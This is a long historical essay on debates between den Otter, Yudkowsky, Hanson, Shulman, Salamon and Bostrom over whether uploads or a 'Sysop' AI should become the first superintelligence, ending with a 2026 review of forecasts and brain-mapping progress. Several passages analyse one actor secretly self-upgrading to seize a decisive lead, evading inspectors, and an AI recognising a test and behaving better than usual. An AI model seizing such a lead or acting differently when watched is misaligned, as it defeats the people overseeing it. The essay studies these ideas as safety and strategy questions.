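In July 1999, Den Otter proposed simultaneous uploading so that no one would have a head start. The project could run on many people's computers, like the SETI search for alien signals, with security to stop anyone "ascending on the sly". He hoped that several superintelligences would emerge at once and compromise, much as nuclear powers have avoided war because each can destroy the other.

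Some of Yudkowsky's objections were about timing. He guessed that one person could upload in 2040, for something like the cost of the Manhattan Project, and that ordinary people could afford to in 2060. Upgrading thousands of people in sync would require cheap uploading, so Yudkowsky said den Otter had committed himself to making sure that nobody upgraded, or even ran themselves for a few million years of experience, during the 20 years in between. Den Otter answered that he needed only the first wave, so he did not have to wait until 2060. But a small first wave would again face the high cost of early uploading, and Yudkowsky later observed that a smaller group was less likely to obtain the technology at all.

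He also doubted that anyone would join a project whose members planned to become gods ahead of the rest of humanity. He thought such a project would have trouble asking the public for help, and that people are good at noticing when someone is trying to make fools of them. Den Otter replied that anyone could have an equal chance by joining, and added, "If you let the others cheat you, you'll only have yourself to blame."

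The size of the group did not matter to den Otter, but it makes a great difference to the plan because cheating becomes more likely as the group grows. If each member has one chance in a thousand of secretly upgrading ahead of the others in each round, a group of 600 gets through a round without a cheater 55 per cent of the time, and a group of 6,000 does so about 0.25 per cent of the time.

He thought that programs without minds of their own might keep the members equal for a time, but conceded that "sooner or later it's every upload for himself". In December 1999 Yudkowsky offered to act as a judge, uploaded but not upgraded, or to write an AI for the job. Den Otter called this an elegant compromise, but noted that Yudkowsky could hide almost anything in the AI's code, so it would "all come down to trust". If Yudkowsky were the judge himself, he would also have to catch cheating by minds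 that got cleverer every round while he stayed the same, and he would presumably fail after a few rounds.

The next March, in a message meant to reopen the discussion (*Otter vs. Yudkowsky*), Yudkowsky complained that den Otter was prejudiced against AIs. On 26 March he made his main objection, that upgrading is "an inherently runaway process, and therefore inherently unsynchronized". He argued that the first person able to rewrite their own source code would either advance beyond everyone else or use the lead to build a separate superintelligence before a rival could. One such failure at any point in the upgrading would ruin the plan. He gave a group of equal superintelligences a 20 to 40 per cent chance of being stable if it ever existed, but did not think anyone could get there from a basement laboratory.

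This argument mainly requires gains that keep compounding, and it does not need a large difference in speed. If every member's ability doubles with each year of work, and one member secretly runs 10 per cent faster than the rest, then by the time the others have doubled ten times, the cheater has doubled eleven times and is twice as able as they are. With a 50 per cent advantage, the cheater would be 32 times as able. In both cases, the advantage has to stay hidden for ten years of the group's experience.

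If the gains shrink instead, the gap between a cheater and the rest of the group tends to narrow. In the earlier example, where the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is half the last, a cheater who is one round ahead has 15 points when everyone else has 10. Four rounds later the cheater has 19.7 and the others have 19.4. In that case, Den Otter's plan could survive a fair amount of cheating, but it would not produce the superintelligences he wanted unless the first gain was very large.

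Speed matters more to whether the cheater is caught than to whether the cheater gains a lead. A member who has found a way to run ten times as fast as the group gets ten months of work done between monthly inspections. If the inspectors are biological humans and the member lives through a day every second, the member gets 7,100 years between inspections. So the plan needs guards who run as fast as anyone they guard, and it would work best while computers were too slow for anyone to run fast. Yudkowsky came close to saying this in 2008, when he wrote that if the first accurate uploads ran at a hundredth of human speed, they would give nobody a special advantage unless someone found a spectacular way to increase their intelligence.

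### How big a lead one project could hold

The same question came up in the 2008 debate about companies and governments. Hanson began with the race to make the first upload. Once a project with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, he expected dozens of groups to try and most to fail within a decade, because few investors will accept losses for longer. After the first success, he expected the others to get much more funding. He also could not think of many different ways to emulate a brain, so he did not see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

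The leader would then try to make its uploads cheaper by taking shortcuts, while checking that they stayed sane. Hanson expected this to improve efficiency by several orders of magnitude before further gains became hard to find. As soon as an upload cost less than some profession's wages, the leader would find selling uploads irresistible, even if selling made leaks more likely. The first project to make an upload might not be the first to sell one. Hanson thought the winners might make trillions, and that a leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but not more.

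Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, replied that a year could be a very long time for a project that can copy its own staff. Once an upload is cheaper than a human engineer, the leading project no longer has to hire anyone. It can replace its few thousand staff of mixed ability, who were already making decent progress, with millions of copies of its best people, running on computers supplied by a government or bought with its profits.

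He described this with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years spent on improving upload design. The hardware, h, is fixed in the short run, and e is the number of uploaded researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h · e(s)

As in the earlier model of research, knowledge doubles at regular intervals if e matches s, ever more slowly if e falls short of s, and ever faster if e exceeds s. In Shulman's equation, ten times as much hardware makes growth ten times as fast but doesn't change its type, although he wrote that it would turn steady growth into an "immediate explosion". A project that had doubled its knowledge every year would then double it about every five weeks, which a competitor might reasonably consider an explosion. The equation ignores the limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once.

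Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion". A profitable product makes a company rich, but anyone with money can invest in research. If the leader uses its uploads to design better uploads, it gives up the rent that other employers would have paid for them, so its research isn't really cheap. James Miller, another economist in the debate, added that a company with a worse design could borrow all the money it needed if lenders expected it to profit eventually.

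Shulman answered that only the leader could turn money into uploaded researchers, while a competitor with a billion dollars would still have to hire humans. His argument is better than Hanson's as long as only the leader has a working design. Hanson assumes that somebody is selling uploads at a market price, but a project that wants to stay ahead may prefer not to sell. Shulman thought such a project could make money without releasing any uploads, for example by having fast uploads write music, books and games to be sold through an existing company. It might also secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and prove its success by immediately writing long original texts on any subject they requested. He thought governments would take over any company they caught doing this, which would give the lead to a state with far more computers.

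The length of the lead depends mostly on how long the design stays secret. Hanson compared the situation to farming and industry, where ideas leaked and early leaders gained only modestly, while Shulman compared it to a wartime weapons project. Hanson warned that the choice of comparison could be self-fulfilling, since a group that expects a war over a technology will hoard it and so give others a reason to do the same. Yudkowsky agreed only for technologies that let a group pull ahead only if it refuses to share. He put nanotechnology in this class, but thought that with AI somebody might be able to take over even after years of honest sharing.

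Hanson also argued that advanced groups depend heavily on one another. In a 1999 essay reprinted in the debate, he wrote that futurists tend to picture self-sufficient tribes like those in which humans evolved, but progress in each part of the modern world relies on progress in all the others. His point has more force among uploads of roughly equal speed. Suppose twenty equal groups share their research, and one becomes 50 per cent more productive and stops publishing but keeps reading the others' work. It can use 20.5 units of research for every 19 available to the others, so it advances about 8 per cent faster. If each fixed amount of research doubles a group's ability, that group is only 1.7 times as able as the others after they have doubled theirs ten times. If the others find out and stop sharing with it, it has only its own 1.5 units of research to their 19.

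Trade protects the others much less if they don't have uploads yet. A thousand uploads running at 10,000 times human speed do about 27,000 years of research in a day, while a million human researchers do about 2,700. The uploads would lose little by ignoring everything the humans published that day.

Yudkowsky described a scenario with this sort of gap, in which one country has working uploads a day before anyone else, at a time when nanotechnology has already produced extremely powerful computers. The uploads start at 10,000 times human speed, so an hour gives them about a year, which they use to become ten times faster. In the second hour they have more than ten years, and they become ten times faster again. Then they start improving their intelligence. They could publish their methods, but they would have to trust that no partner was hiding a way to run ten times as fast as everyone else.

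The scenario needs two tenfold gains in speed, the first from uploads that still have some mental problems. Hanson himself expected gains of several orders of magnitude, so he could hardly object to their size. Five days earlier, Yudkowsky had complained that nobody could get a thousandfold improvement without understanding the software well enough to upgrade the uploads too. His own scenario now relied on a hundredfold improvement. He did not really believe the scenario would happen, because he expected somebody to build an unfriendly AI on such computers first. He offered it to show that races become less stable when the contestants can improve themselves without waiting for suppliers.

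The scenario also depends on having extremely good computers before the first upload. Sandberg (2010) explained why in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about a talk he had given with Shulman. If computing power is the last thing a project needs, its first success will use nearly every computer it can afford, and the project will have to wait for more hardware to run faster minds or more of them. If the last missing piece is an insight, computers may already be far better than necessary, and the project can run many fast copies on the first day. Sandberg called this spare capacity a "hardware overhang" and wrote that it could occur with brain emulations as well as AI.

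Hanson had come to much the same view by the end of November 2008. If scanning and brain models were ready well before computers were cheap, uploads would replace human workers gradually as costs fell. But if computers were already cheap when one group made the last modelling breakthrough, that group could gain enormous wealth "to use as they saw fit". He and Yudkowsky agreed on the slow case and on much of what makes the fast case dangerous.

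Sandberg therefore recommended speeding up brain scanning and the neuroscience that emulation needs, so that the first uploads would arrive while hardware was still scarce. He admitted that this could fail. If the neuroscience still took decades, computers would keep improving in the meantime, and whoever finally solved it would have the largest head start.

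## Whether an enhanced mind would go on changing itself or build a separate AI

Anyone with a long head start could go on improving their own mind or write a program more intelligent than themselves. In September 1998 Yudkowsky predicted on the Extropians list that the first people with enhanced brains would "just create AIs", because designing a new mind is easier than untangling an evolved one. If he was right, human enhancement would lead to seed AI fairly quickly, and the limits on what an upload could do to its own brain would matter much less.

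By July 1999 Yudkowsky thought he had some evidence for this. He had written *Algernon's Law*, which he called a practical guide to enhancing intelligence, and had then turned to AI. He concluded that people who care about enhancement tend to end up working on AI. His only example was himself, and neither technology existed yet when he chose between them.

### Starting again or repairing what exists

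Joe Jenkins, another list member, asked whether designing a mind meant evolving one with genetic algorithms, which vary programs at random and keep the best. Yudkowsky said it did not, and that someone would have to work out what the brain does and how, then program it deliberately. Jenkins also asked why anyone had to untangle the whole brain when they could work on its interfaces. Yudkowsky replied that interfaces would allow only "surface links to pocket calculators", while basic improvements required untangling the rest of the brain. But six months later, his own plan for upgrading an uploaded mind began with interfaces.

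His answer about design makes the two routes look more alike than his prediction suggests. If AI designers must first understand what the brain does, they have to do much of the neuroscience that an upload would need to redesign itself. Someone who knows how a mind works may still find it easier to write a clean version than to alter one in which every part depends on many others. Programmers sometimes rewrite old software for the same reason.

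A rewrite, though, gives up the great advantage of starting from a version that works. An upload can already reason, speak and hold a job, so researchers can compare the result of each edit with a functioning original. A half-finished AI might do nothing useful, and its designers might not know whether they were close to succeeding. An upload also starts with general intelligence, and Yudkowsky expected achieving that to be most of the work of building a seed AI.

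An enhanced person could also do both. Suppose that writing a seed AI would take an upload 100 years of work. An edit that made the upload 10 per cent more productive would cut this to about 91 years, so it would be worth making if it took less than nine years to find and test. If the AI needed 10,000 years of work, shared among copies that could all use the edit, it would save about 900 years. The harder it is to write an AI, the longer a sensible upload would improve itself first. Yudkowsky's prediction is therefore most plausible if useful edits are rare or take a lot of work to find and test, or if writing an AI is fairly easy for someone only slightly cleverer than the best programmers.

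The prediction also depended on the order in which technologies would arrive. Jenkins asked why nobody could upload a human mind and evolve it further. Yudkowsky replied that uploading needs such advanced nanotechnology that somebody would long since have turned the Earth into "a boiling puddle of goo", but he did not say that the approach itself would fail. He was thinking of people with modified living brains, who could not copy themselves or return to a backup. Uploads could do both, which would make self-modification much more attractive to them.

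### The race to write a Sysop

By March 2000, Yudkowsky had a more urgent reason for an enhanced person to write an AI. He used the name "Sysop" for a superintelligence that would run and protect the environment shared by all other minds, much as an operating system runs programs. He argued that the first person to become sufficiently enhanced would see the "crushing necessity" of writing a Sysop before anyone else did, because once one existed, nobody would be able to build a rival without its permission.

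In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length plan for an AI with benevolent goals, Yudkowsky (2001) explained why he thought there should be only one. He imagined a future like that of Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which trillions of minds live in separate software communities. If each new superintelligence founded its own community, most might be good, but one would eventually attack the rest. If defence was stronger than attack, the danger would instead be a community whose rulers created and tortured victims whom no outsider could reach. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new superintelligence has one chance in a thousand of being an aggressor, there is an even chance that at least one of the first 693 will be. He thought a single AI, which he called a Sysop, would prevent both outcomes.

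This is a reason to want to be first, but it does not show that the winner would be an AI. An upload would win by upgrading itself if that were faster than writing a Sysop, so the race favours AI only if the earlier claim about designing and untangling holds.

Rivals might also make deals. Den Otter, as Yudkowsky quotes him, thought that an upload could outsmart other uploads or "understand and make deals with" them, which a mere human could not do with a transhuman AI. Yudkowsky accepted deals between superintelligences only if each could punish the others for cheating, or if they were superrational. Superrational players, a term from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, cooperate because each knows that the others reason in the same way and will reach the same decision. Yudkowsky considered a superrational treaty unthinkable. Such a treaty is easier to imagine between two uploads recently copied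 from the same person, since each has excellent evidence of what the other will choose. But this would help only copies of the same person, and it would help less as edits made them more different.

A rival's Sysop might not be a bad thing. In Yudkowsky's version, it would treat its builder like everyone else, offering each of the six billion people then alive an equal share of the Solar System or the choice of staying on Earth. An upload that expected a rival to build this would have little reason to hurry. Racing makes sense for someone who expects the rival's Sysop to be selfish or badly made, but hurrying also increases the risk of building a bad one.

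Yudkowsky expected the work on benevolence to take at most a tenth as many hours as the rest of the AI, so a project that skipped it would save at most about 9 per cent of its time. He made an exception for a world with so much computing power that people could evolve AIs instead of designing them. Benevolence would then take most of the effort, and humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred. He thought a computer with a thousand times the power of a human brain might even produce an AI by accident. The same computer could run an upload at a thousand times human speed, so by his estimates a society of very fast uploads would already be in danger from careless or accidental AI.

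Some enhanced people would refuse to race because they cared more about remaining themselves than about winning. Their refusal would delay a Sysop only while there were very few enhanced people. If nine in ten would refuse to write a Sysop, there is about a 35 per cent chance that everyone in a group of ten would refuse. In a group of a hundred, the chance is about one in 38,000.

The argument also assumes that the race is short. Yudkowsky pictured a person who already had a molecular computer and could write a Sysop before anyone could react. If the work took several years, rivals and governments would have time to notice, negotiate or interfere.

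### Den Otter's case for keeping control

Den Otter wanted to be among the first superintelligences because he did not trust any other kind. As Yudkowsky quotes him, he thought that a superintelligence would regard humans roughly as people regard ants. In his view, evolution gave humans altruism and honour because they were weak and had to cooperate. A superintelligence would not need to cooperate and would see other minds as competitors for resources.

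He thought that uploading a group would be better for everyone, including people who stayed behind. If uploads kept the main parts of their personalities, the altruists among them would protect ordinary humans, and the rest would probably compromise to avoid a lethal fight. If their personalities changed beyond recognition, humanity would be no worse off than with an AI. He put the chance of survival at above 10 per cent for everyone and up to 50 per cent for the participants.

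This is hard to reconcile with his view of superintelligence. If any sufficiently rational mind discards altruism, the altruistic uploads would too, and nobody would protect the people left behind. Yudkowsky made much the same point, adding that humans were "messy" and so even less likely than an AI to end up near where they started. He considered it much more likely that personalities would not survive. He also thought den Otter had ignored the danger of delay, since nuclear war or runaway nanotechnology could destroy everyone during any extra year spent preparing to upload.

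When Yudkowsky and den Otter returned to the subject in March 2000, Yudkowsky argued that den Otter was treating control as an end in itself. Den Otter had said he wanted to survive and enjoy himself, so control was useful only as far as it helped him do that. If building a Sysop gave him a better chance, Yudkowsky argued, he should build one and let it upgrade him. Yudkowsky had gone further in 1999, claiming that nobody could get from human to superintelligence intact without a superintelligence to help. He called anyone who uploaded before one existed a "suicide volunteer".

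Yudkowsky put AI's chance of success at 10 to 70 per cent, which den Otter called somewhat optimistic but reasonable enough. Yudkowsky put the odds for den Otter's route between one in a billion and one in a thousand. Den Otter replied that those odds applied only if the uploads fought until one was left, and that if they compromised, his chances were about as good as with a Sysop.

Yudkowsky also compared what den Otter could gain from each choice. A share of the Solar System under a Sysop would give him about 10^47 particles to compute with, while winning everything would give him 10^56. Multiplying by the odds gives an expected 10^46 to 7 × 10^46 particles for the Sysop and 10^47 to 10^53 for uploading. If den Otter had wanted as many particles as possible, he should have chosen uploading even on Yudkowsky's figures. Neither man thought he should decide this way. Den Otter said he cared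 about threats more than particles, and Yudkowsky agreed that the difference in wealth was too small to matter. The choice therefore depended on the chances of survival, for which they had only guesses.

A preference for control can still be reasonable when the odds are this uncertain. If a group of uploads came into conflict, den Otter would at least have a chance against opponents of roughly his own strength, but he would have none against a Sysop that turned against him. He said he would rather fight a thousand peers than one vastly superior power. Yudkowsky answered, "If you have to fight, you lose. Period."

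### Whether goals survive a redesign

Yudkowsky preferred an AI mainly because he expected its goals to survive better. In July 1999 he wrote that human minds were "too goddamn messy" and not designed for changes to their architecture. He would trust an AI more than an upload or himself, even if he cared only about his own interests.

Yudkowsky's best evidence came from brain damage. He said that damage to the right side of the brain can paralyse a person's left arm or leg and also leave them unaware of the paralysis, a condition called anosognosia. Such patients invent reasons for not moving the limb and may become angry if corrected. He asked den Otter whether he really trusted himself to get through uploading and upgrading without something similar happening.

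In anosognosia, a patient loses an ability and can't notice the loss. An upload that edits itself and then checks itself could therefore miss a serious fault. But the patient's doctors can easily see the problem, so anosognosia is a much better argument for having an outside observer than for giving up self-modification. An unedited copy of the upload could be that observer. It would easily notice a fault as obvious as a paralysed arm, but it might not notice that the edited copy had become slightly less honest.

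An AI could have the same kind of fault if a bug damaged the part that looked for bugs. Yudkowsky answered that a seed AI would be designed to tolerate change. In *Creating Friendly AI* he suggested, for example, that a program which normally made 1,000 improvements a day should stop improving itself after making 50,000 changes that no programmer had checked. But nobody had built a seed AI, so he was comparing real human weaknesses with an AI's planned strengths.

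Yudkowsky also argued that a mind would want to keep its goals. Den Otter had suggested that a free-thinking superintelligence might discover that pleasure is good by definition and rebuild itself to feel as much of it as possible. Yudkowsky replied that the future version might approve of the change, but the present version has to make the decision and will judge the change by its current goals. *Creating Friendly AI* gives the example of Gandhi, who was free to become evil but had no reason to turn himself into someone who would hurt people, because he cared about them.

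By this reasoning, neither a kind upload nor a kind AI would deliberately become cruel. Either might do so by accident, though, unless it knew what a change would do to its goals. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would compare the expected results of each action with an explicit description of what it wanted. In humans, he thought, goals affect choices through pleasure and pain. A person who can edit their own brain might therefore change what gives them pleasure instead of doing the things that used to give it.

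Uploads would face this danger early. The edits that require the least understanding of the brain are crude chemical ones, which tend to affect mood and motivation. Yudkowsky expected that people would probably be able to observe and control their emotions completely before they could raise their intelligence, and he said he could not predict what would happen next. An upload might therefore change what it wants long before it is clever enough to judge whether the change is wise.

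If programmers give an AI explicit goals and describe kindness badly, the AI may preserve the mistake perfectly. A decent person who uploads already has roughly the right values and only has to keep them. Here too the brain is a working template, because a kind person can be copied without anyone having to define kindness.

### The symmetry reply

In September 1999 den Otter wrote that responsible people would probably try to control an AI with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people. He thought the laws would probably fail and that people might be unable to control how an AI evolved, so he would join "the *uploading* team".

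Yudkowsky replied that if an uploaded den Otter could become a superintelligence and keep any of his motives, selfish or otherwise, somebody could use the same pattern to make a reliably benevolent superintelligence. The following March, Yudkowsky restated this as a dilemma. If any part of den Otter could survive the change, it had been possible to write a safe Sysop all along, and if no part of him could, upgrading would kill him.

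Yudkowsky found the same inconsistency in den Otter's vision of life as a superintelligence, in which "mindless" Sysops would look after everything while den Otter enjoyed himself. He argued that if den Otter could safely build a Sysop that answered to den Otter, he could also build one that protected humanity, because whom a Sysop serves doesn't affect whether its design works.

The reply is effective against den Otter because he expected an AI's motives to be uncontrollable but his own to last. It has a gap as a general argument, because an upload might keep its motives without knowing how they work. It could leave the relevant parts of its brain alone, edit something else, and have an unedited copy check the result, whereas a programmer who wanted to put the same motives into a new AI would need to know how they work. Anyone could readily reuse the method of careful editing, though, and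 they could use it on a kinder person than den Otter. That would defeat his claim that he should go first, but it would be a reason to choose uploading over AI.

The two tasks also have different standards of success. Den Otter was willing to change a great deal and only had to satisfy himself that the resulting mind was still him, whereas a benevolent superintelligence would have to be good for everyone else. A method that preserved one strong motive and lost the rest might be acceptable to den Otter but disastrous for other people.

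Yudkowsky also objected that den Otter made an arbitrary exception for selfishness. Both men believed that evolution had produced human emotions and that a superintelligence could discard them, yet den Otter kept selfishness as the one motive that mattered. Yudkowsky compared this to a bad answer to one of Hofstadter's letter puzzles. If abc becomes abd, what should xyz become? The best answer is wyz, which mirrors the change at the other end of the alphabet. Yudkowsky likened den Otter's reasoning to answering dyz, which copies the d from the example for no good reason.

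Den Otter answered that altruism was no less arbitrary, and compared it to preferring a flavour of ice cream. Yudkowsky largely conceded this in March 2000, calling altruism "inertia" unless some objective morality turned out to support it. Eight months earlier he had called altruism the default state of intelligence, though he gave a superintelligence no better than even odds of being benevolent. If den Otter was right that no motive is privileged, a mind's starting motives matter a great deal, but that alone doesn't favour either uploading or AI.

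### Whether an upload or an AI should go first

By 2001 Yudkowsky no longer relied on intelligence to produce kindness. *Creating Friendly AI* treats benevolence as something programmers have to build. In its FAQ, he considers whether it would be safer for an uploaded human, or a community of them, to become the first superintelligence. He answers that even someone with a working uploading machine should prefer the AI, provided it was obviously more trustworthy than any human.

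Part of his reasoning was that evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse power and to believe whatever serves their own interests, while an AI would have neither tendency unless somebody put it there. He also did not think a community would be much better than an individual. Groups of people are often more reliable than their members because outsiders can see through one person's excuses, but he thought a single well-designed mind could do without this protection. In his exchange with den Otter, he had also warned that minds with the same architecture would probably share its flaws, a particular problem for a community of copies.

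Before trusting an AI, he wanted its programmers to put it through "wisdom tournaments". They would shut down half its mind, give it false information, introduce bugs and biases, and see whether it still made the right moral decisions. Researchers could do something similar to copies of an upload, although each test would mean deliberately deceiving or damaging a person. An AI or an upload might also realise it was being tested and behave better than usual.

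Yudkowsky admitted that in practice people might have to launch an AI that had not met his standard. He thought this would be justified if the extra risk of launching it, rather than waiting or letting an upload go first, was small compared with the danger of a catastrophe from nanotechnology, biological weapons or somebody else's AI. This test could therefore favour the upload if the AI were only moderately trustworthy and the world were fairly safe.

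Later writers on internet forums argued about whether uploads were safe enough for this role. The argument for them is that people know roughly what humans are like. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon called emulations a relatively known quantity compared with AIs, though she showed a picture of marching soldiers as a reminder of the downsides. *3. Uploading*, part of a series of forum posts on AI and ethics, objects that uploads would not be aligned with humanity (have compatible goals), or even with one another, because humans are not aligned with other humans. Uploads might also be able to copy themselves and think a thousand times faster than the police, and most people are tolerable neighbours partly because they can do neither.

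Editing would further weaken the case for uploads. Salamon warned that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". A laboratory that picks the cleverest of a thousand altered copies may also be picking one with different values, which an intelligence test would not reveal. Even an unedited upload might not be quite the person its makers expected. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom wrote that a cruder version of the technology would probably come first and produce a "distorted human-ish mind".

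The safest uploads would therefore be accurate copies of decent people, and would not modify their own minds. They could still be copied and run fast, and they would be very good at research. Someone who wanted superintelligence but was afraid to modify these uploads would probably ask them to work on AI.

### A second transition

Salamon concluded that a world with uploads "is not a stable state". If human researchers can design an AI as capable as themselves, simulated human researchers can do it faster. Uploading would end either in AI or in a lasting halt to research. This version of the argument assumes only that human-level researchers can build AI and that nobody stops all of them from working on it. It does not require an upload to feel threatened by a rival or to find its own brain hard to edit.

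She thought developing uploads before AI could still be useful. The United States was about four years ahead of its nearest competitor in building the atomic bomb. If a project had a similar lead in uploading and could run its researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to make AI safe. That period would also be quieter. She mentioned Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months, as computers improve. Uploads would speed up along with the computers, so to them the computers would stop getting faster.

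The 4,000 years are valuable only if the leading project spends them on safety and its researchers can keep having useful ideas for that long. A project that believed in the race to write a Sysop might instead use its speed to build the first AI that seemed to work, in a few weeks of real time.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered what would happen if AI arrived after human minds had been uploaded. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, calls this a "second transition". Bostrom expected it to be less explosive than if AI arrived today, because the uploads would already be numerous and fast. An AI that thinks at 10,000 times human speed does about 27 years of thinking in a day. In that day, a biological supervisor has one day of thinking time to keep up, while an upload running at 1,000 times human speed has 2.7 years. The upload would still be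 slower than the AI, but it could examine much more of the AI's work than a biological supervisor could. If the uploads had also become more intelligent, the gap would be smaller still.

The drawback is that humanity would have to survive two transitions. Suppose, with invented figures, that going straight to AI carries a 30 per cent risk of disaster and the arrival of uploads carries a 10 per cent risk. Going through uploads would then be safer only if it cut the later risk from AI to below about 22 per cent. A later risk of 20 per cent, for example, would bring the total to 28 per cent. Bostrom thought that emulation probably reduced the risk of the first transition, but that it was unclear whether this made up for having a second.

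Research on uploading might also produce AI before it produced any uploads. Bostrom thought that attempts at brain emulation would probably lead first to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a particular person. He considered this one of the worse ways to reach AI, because programmers could succeed without fully understanding what they had built. The resulting mind would have neither human values nor carefully designed ones. Salamon listed computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience as the main requirements for emulation. She said progress in any of them would also help brain-like AI, but was not sure whether emulation or AI would benefit more. If AI benefits more, it will be built before any upload exists to choose between changing itself and writing a separate AI.

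In The Conversation, at least, Bostrom preferred to raise the intelligence of biological humans first, perhaps through genetic engineering and better institutions. He did not expect this to let people keep up with machines. Like Yudkowsky in 1998, he expected more intelligent people to build AI, and he thought they would do it sooner than anyone else could. He still thought the earlier arrival of AI was worth accepting, because more competent people would be in charge when it happened.

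## Which was expected first, and what has happened since

Enhanced people can be in charge when superintelligent AI arrives only if they exist before it does. In an appendix to *The Plan to Singularity*, published in January 2000, Yudkowsky gave expected dates for seven technologies. As of December 2026, four of those dates have passed.

| Technology | Forecast | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
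| Nanotechnology that builds things atom by atom | 2010 | Nobody has built it |
| Adults re-engineered to be more rational | 2015 | None |
| AI | 2020 | Systems that outperform people at many intellectual tasks |
| Headbands that join a mind to a computer | 2020 | Implants that help some paralysed people, but do not make anyone cleverer |
| People modified as children who are old enough to contribute | 2030 | None |
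| Uploading | 2040 | Partial models of a fly's brain |
| Widespread uploading | 2060 | None |

Yudkowsky labelled the dates "CRNS", for "Current Rate No Singularity". Each was his guess at when a technology would arrive if work continued at the pace of 2000 without help from the others. The date for AI assumed no molecular computers. The date for uploading assumed no nanotechnology, even though his date for nanotechnology was 30 years earlier. The dates were therefore estimates of how far away each technology was, not a prediction of the order in which they would appear.

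Yudkowsky gave a range only for nanotechnology. He thought there was a 95 per cent chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020, with 2012 as the midpoint, then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. In 1995, *Wired* had quoted Drexler as expecting it in 2015.

His date for AI is hard to judge because he did not define the term there. If he meant a machine that could take over its own development, 2020 was too early, though still much closer to right than his other dates that have passed.

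### Nanotechnology as the deadline

Yudkowsky used the list to find deadlines. He expected the invention of nanotechnology to lead quickly to nuclear war, or to war with nanotechnological weapons that could kill everyone. He thought nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that helped keep the Cold War cold, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack them. He therefore concluded that something more intelligent than humans had to exist before nanotechnological weapons did.

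He expected that at current rates nothing would be ready in time, with AI arriving ten years too late and uploading thirty. But he thought that money and programmers could speed up AI, while the technologies behind uploading were much harder to accelerate. He concluded that people should build a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

He expected re-engineered adults to arrive five years before AI, so his preference for AI depended on how easily people could speed it up, not on its arriving first. He did consider enhancing adults in an emergency by attaching tiny devices to their neurons, in the hope of producing someone able to write a seed AI. But machines able to work safely inside a brain would be more advanced than machines that could kill people in the open air, so the weapons would probably come first.

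He also used the deadline to argue against people who preferred uploading. He said that even if minds that began as humans were likely to be kinder, sabotaging AI projects would be a mistake, because the infighting would slow both routes and make a nanotechnological war more likely.

Yudkowsky was right about investment. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts spending on AI at hundreds of billions of dollars and annual spending on emulation in the low tens of millions, which makes AI spending several thousand times larger. But he was wrong about the deadline. Nanotechnology did not arrive in the period in which he had given it a 95 per cent chance of arriving, and without that deadline his argument gives no reason to prefer AI in 2010 to enhanced humans in 2040. He had accepted that both AI and nanotechnology might develop at "a more relaxed rate", but thought nobody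 could count on having until 2020.

### Genes, implants and uploads in 1999

Other Extropians doubted that anything short of uploading would make much difference. In September 1999 Robert Bradbury pointed to news of a gene that had made laboratory mice more intelligent. Eugene Leitl, another regular on the list, replied in *RE: Singularity?* (Leitl, 1999) that even if the technique worked in people and became common, it would have no measurable effect for 25 to 30 years. He added that each further improvement would take another two decades, because the next generation would have to grow up, and that the technique would do nothing for people already born.

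Leitl thought that useful brain implants would need nanotechnology, because nobody could push a million wires into tissue as soft as jelly. An adult's brain might also not be adaptable enough to learn to use them. He argued that by the time engineers had solved these problems, they could also make computers the size of buildings, and somebody would surely use those for something more powerful than an implant. To enhance humans, he wrote, "essentially you'll need to be able to do uploads".

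Bradbury agreed that explosive improvement might require uploading, but he expected fast links between living brains and outside software to help a good deal. He argued that brains already existed, whereas nobody would work on connecting uploads to the world until uploads existed. He imagined a person and a program improving each other's work, with the person complaining that the "silly computer" had written an algorithm to eliminate all libertarianism instead of only the dogmatic kind.

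That joke now seems a fair description of working with an AI coding assistant. Bradbury was right that outside software could help people without uploading, though the useful link turned out to be a keyboard rather than an implant. Leitl was right about genes. His 25 to 30 years end between 2024 and 2029, and nobody has begun to raise human intelligence by editing genes. Yudkowsky's date of 2030 for people modified as children can no longer be met, since a child modified today would be about three by then.

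Leitl also predicted that "human-coded AI will never become relevant". He was wrong if he meant that people would never build powerful AI, but programmers did not write today's systems in the way he and Yudkowsky argued about.

### Brain emulation since 2008

When Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap in 2008, the only animal with a complete map of its neural connections was a roundworm with 302 neurons. Researchers have since made such maps, called connectomes, for much larger brains. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

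| Animal | Neurons in the brain or nervous system | Connections mapped | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | About ten complete maps | Basic movement |
| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brains imaged, with checking still under way in 2025 | Some eye movements and responses to visual motion |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete brains of both sexes | Parts of feeding and grooming |
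| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 120,000 neurons | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Coarse brain-wide activity |

The fruit fly's brain is the largest for which a complete, checked map exists. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain presented a map of a male fly's central nervous system, including the brain, in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. The map contains 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

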